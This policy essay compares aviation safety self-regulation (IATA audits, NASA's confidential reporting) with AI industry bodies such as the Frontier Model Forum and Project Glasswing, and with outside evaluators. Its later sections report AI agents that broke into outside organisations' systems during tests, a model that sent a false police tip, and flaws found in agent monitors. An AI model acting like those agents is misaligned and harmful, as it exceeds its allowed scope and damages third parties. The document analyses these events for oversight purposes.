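| 31 December 2006 | Sign a contract for an audit | 6 | 0 |
| 31 December 2007 | Complete the audit | 3 | 3 |
| 31 December 2008 | Correct every finding and join the registry | 1 | 8 |

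The 21 airlines that left made up about 8 per cent of the 250 members IATA had in January 2007. At that point 117 members still had no audit, according to Sobie, and IATA's director general, Giovanni Bisignani, had just sent the first six termination letters. He called the recipients "very small airlines you've probably never heard of".

Losing those airlines did IATA little harm, but it worried about losing more. It spent $3 million on a programme of trial audits and training courses that helped 180 airlines prepare, and set aside $8 million to pay for its members' audits in 2009. By April of that year, all 224 remaining members were on the registry.

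The first six terminations probably persuaded the other members that IATA would enforce the audit requirement. They don't show whether it would have expelled a major airline, because it seems never to have faced that decision. Large airlines had the staff and money to pass the audit, and their alliance partners expected them to. IATA also gave its members three years to comply and paid for much of the work, so an airline that wanted to stay could realistically do so.

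### Whether audits prevent accidents

IATA regularly compares accident rates for airlines on and off the registry. The first two rows below come from its 2023 announcement, the third from its guide to membership benefits, and the last from IATA (2026). IATA has since revised its definition of an accident, so the years are not exactly comparable.

| Period | Accidents per million flights, on the registry | Accidents per million flights, off the registry | Ratio |
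|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2023 | 1.40 | 3.49 | 2.5 |
| 2022 | 0.70 | 2.82 | 4.0 |
| 2023 | 0.69 | 1.08 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 0.98 | 2.55 | 2.6 |

The airlines in the two columns differ in much more than whether they have passed an audit, though an IATA fact sheet presents this kind of comparison as "the positive results of IOSA".

Airlines on and off the IOSA registry fly different aircraft. IATA says operators of smaller aircraft that don't qualify for IOSA have a separate voluntary assessment. Turboprops, which are mostly smaller propeller aircraft, had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, while jets had 1.03. IATA's figures imply that turboprops made about 3.7 million flights that year and that airlines off the registry made about 8.2 million flights in total. In the extreme case where those airlines flew all the turboprops and audits made no difference, the accident rates would be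 about 1.0 per million flights on the registry and 2.4 off it, very close to the actual figures. Some registered airlines do fly turboprops, so the type of aircraft probably explains only part of the gap, but it could be a large part.

Accident rates also vary with where an airline is based. Airlines based in Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 0.16 for those based in North Asia. Some of that difference comes from airports and national regulators. Airport facilities contributed to 16 per cent of the year's accidents worldwide, and an airline's audit doesn't certify the airports it uses.

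Expelling airlines with high accident rates also lowers the members' average rate without preventing any accidents. Suppose 100 airlines fly equally often, and 90 have one accident per million flights while ten have five. Their combined rate is 1.4. If the association expels the ten, its members' rate falls to 1.0, but the rate for all 100 airlines is still 1.4.

Finally, the numbers are small. IATA's *Safety Report* (2026) counts 51 accidents in 2025, 30 involving airlines on the registry and 21 involving airlines off it. A few more or fewer accidents in either group would change the ratio considerably.

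A fairer test would follow each airline before and after its first audit and compare it with similar airlines still waiting for theirs. Even this would be difficult, since most airlines would have no accidents in either period. The audits probably made some airlines safer, because the airlines had to correct what the auditors found, but the published rates don't show by how much.

### Reporting to NASA

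On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines (NASA, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, 2026).

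The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that pilots would hesitate to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA agreed partly because it wanted the data for its research on human error (NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*). The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

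Anyone can file a report, on paper or online. The form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. NASA leaves the reporter's name on both kinds of report.

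For any other report, NASA passes on the lesson without the reporter's name. If a hazard looks urgent, its analysts alert whoever can fix it. After an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. NASA issued 36 alerts in February 2026, but it cannot order anyone to act on them.

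The analysts may call the reporter for more details. NASA then returns the strip with a time stamp and keeps no copy. It removes anything else that could identify the people involved, merges reports about the same event and destroys the originals. Fewer than 20 per cent of reports enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

The reporter gains two separate protections, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. First, the FAA may not use the report in an enforcement action unless it concerns a crime or an accident. Second, if the FAA learns about the violation in some other way, it may still record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if all of these conditions hold:

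- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs 1,000 feet too high, and a controller's radar records it. If she reports the mistake on the third day, she can show the FAA her stamped strip and keep her licence. If she waits until the twelfth day, the FAA still cannot use her report, but it can use the radar evidence to suspend her licence. If the FAA records a violation against her and she makes another mistake two years later, even a prompt report won't spare her a penalty. She can still file as many reports as she likes, because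 only an FAA finding of a violation uses up the waiver.

This gives pilots a selfish reason to report, since the form takes about half an hour and can protect them from a penalty if radar recorded their mistake. The system depends on pilots trusting NASA with their names. The FAA says NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. In 2025 NASA's *Supporting Statement* estimated that ASRS would receive about 126,000 a year. Monthly totals now generally exceed 10,000, although the total for February 2026 was 8,846, with just over half of those reports coming from airline and air taxi pilots. Processing reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 each.

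### Company programmes and pooled data

About 85 per cent of ASRS reports now arrive through airlines, which forward their employees' reports. Many of these come from Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), which are company schemes for employee reporting. Smaller operators can share a program. The Air Charter Safety Foundation collected 1,072 reports from 292 participating members in the first half of 2025, according to its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025).

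The FAA also runs Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which lets users search many safety databases at once (SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)* (2025)). One airline's records might contain a single unusual approach to a runway, while the pooled records contain dozens. By August 2015, 45 airlines and 15 business operators had joined. Rosenkrans (2015), in *Peripheral Vision*, describes how minimal cost and tight security made business operators willing to take part. ASIAS is a club good, like the threat warnings an AI body might offer, and it becomes more useful as more operators contribute.

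Collecting data does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB criticised the FAA and the army for a lack of proactive data sharing and safety analysis. Bloomberg Government's *FAA’s Failure to Act on Safety Risks Blamed for Midair Collision* (2026) reports that NTSB officials also blamed the FAA for failing to monitor and act on safety risks in the area.

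### What to forgive

People will report less if a regulator punishes them for what they report, but a regulator that forgives everything reported lets pilots break rules on purpose and escape punishment by filing a report each time.

Protecting people who report their own mistakes makes the most sense when those mistakes are hard to see from outside, because the regulator then gives up few penalties it would otherwise have imposed. Suppose 1,000 pilots a year make the same mistake and the FAA would catch only 20 of them. If 400 pilots report in return for protection, the FAA gives up at most 20 penalties and learns of at least 380 cases it would have missed. If the FAA would have caught 900 of the 1,000, it would give up at least 300 penalties for the same 400 reports and learn of at most 100 new cases.

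The case for forgiveness is also stronger when people have other reasons to be careful. A pilot who escapes a fine still doesn't want to crash, so forgiveness probably makes her only slightly more careless. An executive who isn't on the aircraft doesn't have that incentive, so the case for forgiving a company is weaker.

Aviation usually protects the report but punishes concealment, recklessness and failure to correct a known problem, an approach often called "just culture". ASRS does some of this. People who miss its 10-day reporting limit risk a penalty, and deliberate violations earn no waiver. But NASA cannot punish anyone for failing to correct a problem, so the FAA and employers have to do that.

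This answer works well for the pilot who misheard an instruction, but less well for a mechanic who skips an inspection because his supervisor wants the aircraft back by morning, then signs for the work anyway. Two days later, while the aircraft is still flying, he regrets it and considers filing a report.

The mechanic acted deliberately, so he would get no waiver. His false signature may also be a crime, in which case NASA would send his report to the Justice Department with his name on it. If he knows this, he will probably keep quiet, and nobody will learn about a supervisor who may be pressing other mechanics to do the same. Yet if the rules forgave him completely, a signature in a maintenance log would be poor evidence that the work was done.

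Anonymity is also a problem, because only one mechanic worked on that aircraft that night. An alert could protect his identity only by omitting the details needed to find the aircraft.

A better rule for this case would reduce but not cancel the mechanic's penalty if he reported in time for the airline to ground the aircraft. The airline would face a heavier penalty if it then kept the aircraft in service or did nothing about the supervisor. That penalty would be for what the airline did after the report, so it would discourage reporting much less. Some mechanics would still stay silent to avoid even a reduced penalty, and inspectors would have to find their omissions in other ways.

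### Fewer reports, or fewer incidents

The Air Charter Safety Foundation received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. If, for example, its members had 350 incidents in January and reported 60 per cent of them, the June figure could mean that incidents fell to about 243 and the reporting rate stayed the same. It could equally mean that there were still 350 incidents and members reported only 42 per cent. The foundation lists better safety, seasonal weather and lower participation as possible reasons. AIN (2025) considers lower participation more likely because ASRS was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month, but most of those come from airlines rather than charter operators.

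A fall in the number of reports can therefore be a bad sign. The US Air Force's transport units were on course for 543 reports in the 2025 financial year, down from 688 the year before, and The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) treats the decline as a concern.

Other changes can affect the count just as much. In 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, ASRS received 39 per cent fewer reports than in 2019. Easier electronic filing increases the number of reports, and several people may report the same event. NASA does not verify the reports, as its *ASRS Database Online* warns. They are useful for identifying hazards and understanding how people came to make mistakes, but they are a poor measure of how often either occurs.

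To estimate the true rate, an airline needs a source that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. For example, it could count the altitude errors in its flight-recorder data and check how many its pilots had reported. A body that ranked its members by the number of reports they filed would mostly encourage them to file fewer.

### What AI developers could borrow

Simpson and colleagues want voluntary programmes that reduce AI risks without imposing excessive burdens on firms. A common audit could reduce the burden, as it did for airlines, if large customers accepted it in place of their own checks. But AI developers rarely sell one another's models under their own names, so they have less reason than airlines to insist that their competitors pass an audit.

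Confidential reporting would need more adaptation. With the name removed, a pilot's report could have come from any of many thousands of pilots, but a detailed account of a failure in a leading AI model may point to one of a handful of developers. A neutral recipient could still tell the developer and its regulator which model was involved without exposing the employee who reported the failure, provided enough colleagues also knew about it.

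Outsiders have more difficulty detecting failures inside an AI company than the faulty certificates that certificate authorities must report publicly, so protecting the people who report those failures is more valuable. The public can still learn from protected reports. In a CircleID essay on a proposed AI reporting system, a pilot notes that ASRS keeps individual reports confidential but opens its database and bulletins to every pilot. He accepts that withholding information can be legitimate, but does not think a company's embarrassment is a good enough reason.

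## The Frontier Model Forum and Project Glasswing: services without sanctions

Six large AI developers exchange safety warnings in confidence through the Frontier Model Forum, an association they fund and govern. In a separate programme, Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model it had not released to the public. Both provide services that an outsider might want, but neither is known to have penalised an AI developer for carelessness.

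### Six members and a small budget

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum writes guidance on good safety practice, supports research and passes information between companies. It focuses on severe dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit that is funded by its members' fees and does not lobby.

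Those fees are small. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. The 2025 figure works out to about $500,000 per member if all six paid equally. In the nuclear industry, INPO's 2010 budget was 33 times the Forum's 2025 revenue. The Forum needs far less because it doesn't inspect anyone, but it could hardly start inspecting on its present income.

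Each member appoints one director, according to tax filings that Siviq reproduces. Most of the directors in the annual report work on policy or public affairs, including OpenAI's, who is its head of national security policy. INPO answers to the utilities' chief executives, who can order repairs at their own plants. A head of policy probably can't delay a model's release, so a director who accepted the others' criticism might still be unable to act on it.

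In the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders also promised an advisory board with members from a range of backgrounds. The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only an executive director, Chris Meserole, and the board of company representatives.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists several conditions for joining. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and publish guidelines for dealing with those risks. It must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research and evaluations, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. These are serious conditions, but the page mentions no checks after admission and no procedure for expelling a member whose practices get worse.

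The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. Several more companies would probably qualify under that definition, but xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not members. It is unclear whether any of them has applied.

Companies can get much of the Forum's work without joining. Its technical reports are public. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million collaboration between the four founding companies and several philanthropists, helped pay for a set of 322 questions that test whether a model can solve practical problems in virus research. Regulators, academics and developers' safety teams can all use the questions. This may be the Forum's most useful work for the public, but it gives a company no reason to fear expulsion, because the Forum can withhold only its private exchange of warnings.

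### What members exchange

All the members signed an agreement to share information in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricts the exchange to members and to three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including details of the attackers;
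- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own.

If researchers at one Frontier Model Forum company find a prompt that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, they can send the prompt to the other members, who can try it on their own models and block it if it works. The recipients may use it only for safety and security. The Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, safety evaluations and plans for responding to incidents.

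Each company decides whether and when to send a warning. The Forum's published descriptions of the agreement include no deadline or minimum contribution, so a member could apparently receive everyone else's warnings and send none. The others would have trouble noticing, because they don't know what its researchers have found. Certificate authorities, by contrast, have 72 hours to report a failure, and outsiders can often discover it themselves.

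In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve legitimate research or an attack. The May brief calls the first year's results promising and says the exchange led to concrete improvements at member companies.

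Neither document describes any of those improvements or reports how many warnings members sent, how many came from each company or how quickly the recipients acted. Some secrecy is justified, since a published jailbreak would help attackers. But the Forum could publish monthly totals, as NASA does for aviation reports, to show whether companies use the channel regularly.

The May brief defends the voluntary approach, arguing that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to regulatory penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. It also argues that a warning to other companies should not automatically create a duty to report to the government. Under its proposal, reports would be mandatory only for events that meet a precise definition, while near misses and early signs of trouble would be better handled through voluntary channels. This is sensible for a jailbreak that works on every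 company's models, but less reassuring for a company's own mistakes, because the company that knows most about a near miss may have the strongest reason to keep quiet.

People outside the member companies also find flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that independent researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell developers about jailbreaks. The Forum said in February that it would try sharing information with non-members, but planned to start with other frontier developers.

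The Forum's latest project could make stricter rules easier to write. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale that the Forum has opened for comment until 21 December 2026. It scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four questions: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Anthropic had earlier drafted a similar scale with its Glasswing partners. The Forum's scale grades jailbreaks rather than companies, but members could use it to set a duty, for instance by promising to report any critical jailbreak to one another within three days.

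### Sharing that protects revenue

Companies need less persuading to share warnings that protect their own business. In April 2026 some members began to work together against adversarial distillation, in which someone sends a developer's model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model acquires many of the original's abilities at a fraction of the cost, so the developer faces a cheaper competitor.

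Developers have good reason to cooperate against copiers, because a copier blocked by one company can open accounts with another. A company that passes on the details loses little by helping its rivals, and expects them to do the same.

The public may benefit as well. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) pointed out to a congressional subcommittee that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards. If the copier releases the new model openly, criminals can use it without safeguards. He said that no effort to secure American infrastructure would work unless the country also dealt with adversarial distillation.

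That may be right, but cooperation against copiers is weak evidence that developers would report their own failures. A company that warns others about a copier protects its own sales and blames an outsider. If it reports that its own model has broken into somebody's computers, it embarrasses itself and may be sued.

### Legal protection with an expiry date

Sharing information with competitors carries legal risks even when the purpose is safety. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies limited protection from liability and antitrust claims when they share information about cyberattacks with one another or with the government, according to the American Public Power Association. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that the act also exempts this information from public-records requests and protects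 legal privilege.

The Act covers indicators of cyber threats and measures for defending against them, which probably includes much of what Forum members share about attempted break-ins. It probably does not cover a discovery that a model can help someone grow a virus, although such discoveries are among the most important things members could share.

Congress has also made the protection unreliable. The Act expired on 1 October 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for months at a time. The February 2026 renewal applied retroactively to the lapse, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, but companies could not have counted on that in October. Alger (2026), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, quotes a security executive who said some organisations stopped sharing altogether until Congress restored the protections.

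The Act's current extension runs out on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own version by early November. Rand Paul, a senior senator, will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

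Antitrust law also affects what a body of competitors can do to its members. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 statement by the two federal antitrust agencies treats properly designed exchanges of technical threat information as unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Agreements on when to release models or how fast to develop them are much riskier. Meserole asked for clearer guidance in June, particularly on distillation. In September, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division invited developers to bring him their concerns. But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, objected that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging".

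Even favourable guidance would bind only the agencies that issued it, so state governments or private companies could still sue. The Forum would risk such a lawsuit if it expelled a developer because, like the chemical makers' association, it has no equivalent of the Maloney Act to protect it.

### Access to a restricted model

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026 alongside Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. More than 50 organisations received early access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. They could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers had anything comparable.

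This service is more valuable than the Forum's, at least for a company with a lot of software to defend. A bank that loses access to a warning channel might miss a few useful messages, but without Mythos it might leave serious flaws in its systems that its competitors have found and fixed in theirs. Anthropic can also withdraw access from one partner without consulting the others.

But Anthropic has this leverage over partners only while no one else offers a similar model, so it must stay ahead with each new release. OpenAI had started its own programme for security specialists, Trusted Access for Cyber, two months earlier. By the end of April, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved one of its complex simulated attacks, so an organisation that Anthropic excluded might have turned to OpenAI within weeks.

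Anthropic's control over access also gives it power over companies that use Mythos, but AI safety depends more on the companies that build frontier models. Anthropic could cut off a bank that misused Mythos, for example. If Anthropic itself were careless, its partners could complain or stop using the model, but they could not block a release. Google and Microsoft are partners that also develop frontier models, and neither is likely to let a competitor decide whether its own models are safe enough.

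### Hall's independent body

Andrew Hall, an academic who advises technology companies, sees Glasswing as a possible start for real self-regulation. In *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, he proposes turning it into an independent body that covers every frontier developer and has its own board and funding. He thinks competitors would find it much easier to submit to a shared institution than to one led by Anthropic.

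The body Hall proposes would test models before release under standard procedures that developers could prepare for. Companies would make binding commitments to act on its findings. Hall suggests several ways to enforce these commitments, including contracts, insurance conditions and existing law against deceptive business practices. He also wants cloud providers and large customers to require the body's certificate, so that a developer that refused to take part would lose access to much of its market.

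Hall has some experience of how hard this is. He helped design Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about what users may post, but no other company has joined it. A developer can bind itself fairly easily, but persuading its rivals to accept the same limits is much harder. If it accepts them alone, it may lose business to those rivals.

When OpenAI announced its own security initiative, it said that it wanted to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use and who doesn't". Hall reads this as a criticism of how Anthropic picked its Glasswing partners. Independence would address that complaint, but an independent body couldn't guarantee the early access that makes Glasswing attractive. Anthropic can offer that access because it owns the model. An independent body would need developers to promise it access, and a developer could break that promise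 in a dispute.

Hall's proposal therefore depends heavily on the cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could make certification almost unavoidable, but they might exempt their own models. Hall recognises that a badly designed body could become a cartel and force competitors to beg established companies for licences. Standard tests with published pass marks would help, since a rejected developer could then show that it had met the requirements. But such tests would also make it easier to train a model to pass without making it safer.

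He also wants the body to look beyond cybersecurity because he thinks the public's deeper worry is that a few companies will reshape jobs, information and politics without anyone else having a say. The worry is real, but a private body is a strange way to address it. Experts who can test whether a model finds software flaws have no special authority to decide how much unemployment is acceptable, and a body of AI companies that claimed to settle such questions might add to public resentment.

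### The incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. In most cases, the models were supposed to attack simulated targets in a cybersecurity test but could reach the internet. The companies had not intended any of the intrusions.

The table relies mainly on the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the dates of the Hugging Face attack and of OpenAI's discovery. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) gives the month when Anthropic's incidents began. "Not given" means none of these sources gives a date.

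| Developer and target | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, an AI company | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected the attack itself | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Not given | Not given | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister |
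| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Not given | Anthropic contacted them, date not given | 30 July |
| Meta: one company | Not given | Not given | Not given | 5 August |
| Google: three companies | May | Not given | Not given | 18 September |

OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack within ten days, but Hugging Face had already disclosed it. The Medicare case took 98 days to become public. The Australian government said the agent had reached no personal information, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident. Google's incidents came out between 110 and 140 days after they happened, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

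These delays could mean that a company hid an incident or that it hadn't noticed one. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, so it may well have published soon after finding them, even though the first had happened at least about three months earlier. Google may have known about its cases in May and kept them quiet all summer, or it may have discovered them in September, in which case its monitoring was poor but its disclosure was fairly quick. Outsiders cannot judge a company's candour without the date of discovery, so a reporting rule should require companies to disclose that date.

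Some of the disclosures count in favour of the voluntary approach. Anthropic looked for incidents that nobody outside the company had reported and then published them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the OpenAI case, developers quickly found similar incidents that no one had previously discovered or disclosed. That also suggests companies had not looked very hard until a competitor's embarrassment gave them a reason to.

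Anthropic, Meta and Google were also all using the same contractor, Irregular, to run the tests involved in their incidents. A spokesperson for Irregular said that Meta's case involved a problem in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Anyone who noticed that problem in April or May could have spared other developers some trouble with a short private message. The Forum's agreement seems broad enough to cover such a message, since it includes models' ability to act autonomously and carry out cyberattacks, and lists safety evaluations among the permitted uses.

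No public evidence shows that anyone used the Forum's channel for these incidents. The Associated Press does not mention the Forum in its timeline. On 10 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the latest item in the news list on the Forum's website was still the February progress report. The exchange is confidential, so members may have warned one another privately. If they did so before July, several companies still discovered the same kind of failure months late.

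In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website 83 days earlier. The police system marked the tip as spam. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported in September that AI agents had tried to hack into a Canadian government website in May and June, apparently without success. It could not say with confidence whose agents they were. Outsiders can catch some failures, but often only if an agent leaves traces on a system they can examine.

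On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, he said that information about the safety of frontier models comes mainly from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures. Letting victims and users report would reduce the advantage a developer gains by staying silent, and would extend reporting beyond the Forum's six members. Matias and Zhang are particularly concerned about models that anyone can download. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A few large companies sharing information among themselves might not learn of a real one.

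### What a member would lose

Losing the Forum's warnings would probably hurt a member, but may not hurt enough to make it accept a burdensome rule. Suppose the members find 60 important flaws a year and share them all. The largest finds 30 and the other five find six each. If the Forum expelled the largest member, that company would lose 30 warnings a year, and each of the others would lose 30 of the 54 it had been receiving. The expelled company could also arrange a direct exchange with one or two of them, since nothing in the Forum's published terms prevents this.

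The other members would therefore have more to lose from the expulsion than the offender would, and they might also have to defend an antitrust claim. A milder penalty would be more credible. The Forum could delay a member's access to warnings until that member had reported its own incidents. It would have to make an exception for the most urgent dangers, because withholding a warning from a careless developer could hurt the public more than the developer.

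Glasswing passes the first test more easily, since a software company would be worse off without a model that finds flaws no other tool can. Anthropic could exclude a small partner without much harm to itself, but it would be more reluctant to exclude Google or Amazon, which are also important suppliers of its computing power. Neither exclusion would discipline a frontier developer for what it does with its own models.

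At least three of the Forum's members seem to want a different institution for that job. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a separate safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

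## Outside evaluators: testing that depends on the developer's consent

The Frontier Model Forum does not inspect its members, so independent checks on frontier models come mostly from small nonprofits and government institutes. Anyone can test a model after its release, but outsiders need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model or a company's internal records. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI models could cause catastrophes, has received this permission from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, but it too relies on voluntary agreements.

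### What each side wants

Outside testers can find flaws that a developer's own testers miss. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A company that learns of such flaws privately has a chance to fix them before an attacker, or one of its own models, exploits them.

An outside audit also gives a developer credibility that it cannot give itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a good audit can win over hesitant customers and government agencies, support the company's case in court and give insurers the data they need to offer cover. They point out that a careless developer can now make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, so careful developers have the most to gain. Several of the paper's authors work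 for METR and other evaluators, which would benefit from more demand for audits. But the commercial argument is reasonable, since airlines paid for a common safety audit once their partners accepted the results.

In return, evaluators need time, the freedom to publish, and access to both the model and records of how the company trained it and decided to release it. Tests alone are weak evidence because a model may behave differently outside them. In WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says it is "very difficult" to learn much from a test about how a model behaves in other settings. Internal records can help an evaluator judge how far to trust the results.

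### Who decides what in a typical engagement

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six weeks and asks an outside group to test whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The developer has already chosen the question and the deadline. It will usually offer black-box access, so the evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers but can't examine its inner workings. If they ask for another two weeks, the developer can release the model without waiting.

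Developers and outside evaluators work under confidential contracts written for each evaluation. According to Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed practice up to December 2025, developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. The document a developer publishes with a new model may mention outside testing without naming the testers or describing their methods. Developers also often update models without letting evaluators test them again.

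Some evaluators depend on developers for money. METR refuses payment from them but accepts free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research*.

A developer that refuses outside testing breaks no law unless a statute requires an audit, and it may not suffer much embarrassment even if it had promised to take part. Leading developers agreed in 2023 to let Britain's institute test their models. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024, but that it was unclear whether OpenAI had provided any model before release. Two months later, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements, also voluntary, to give the American institute access to models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

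Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much an audit can prove. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they want all frontier developers to reach it. They give METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage by its models as an early example. According to METR, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of its internal critique, written answers and interviews with key employees for that review.

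They recommend that the most advanced developers soon be audited at Level 2, where auditors would see more non-public material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at Levels 3 or 4. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any company deception serious enough to change their conclusions.

They would give auditors access to the model's internals, its training, the company's use of computing power, records of management decisions and interviews with staff. How much auditors saw would depend on the purpose of the audit. To protect trade secrets, a company could show its most sensitive documents to only part of the team, on its own premises. Better access would let auditors catch a company that misled them, but a company with something to hide could still decline the audit.

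### Six days at OpenAI

A public failure can make a developer much more willing to give outside evaluators access. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood researcher work in its offices. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

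The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. The investigators started with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check how complete the full set was, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' shared message board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

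OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could cover, and METR agreed to limit itself to seven questions, mainly about what the agents had done and why. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective and whether its plans to fix the problem were adequate. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely run such tests again would probably have started with the excluded questions.

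The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and had also denied its own researchers access. METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, according to The Decoder.

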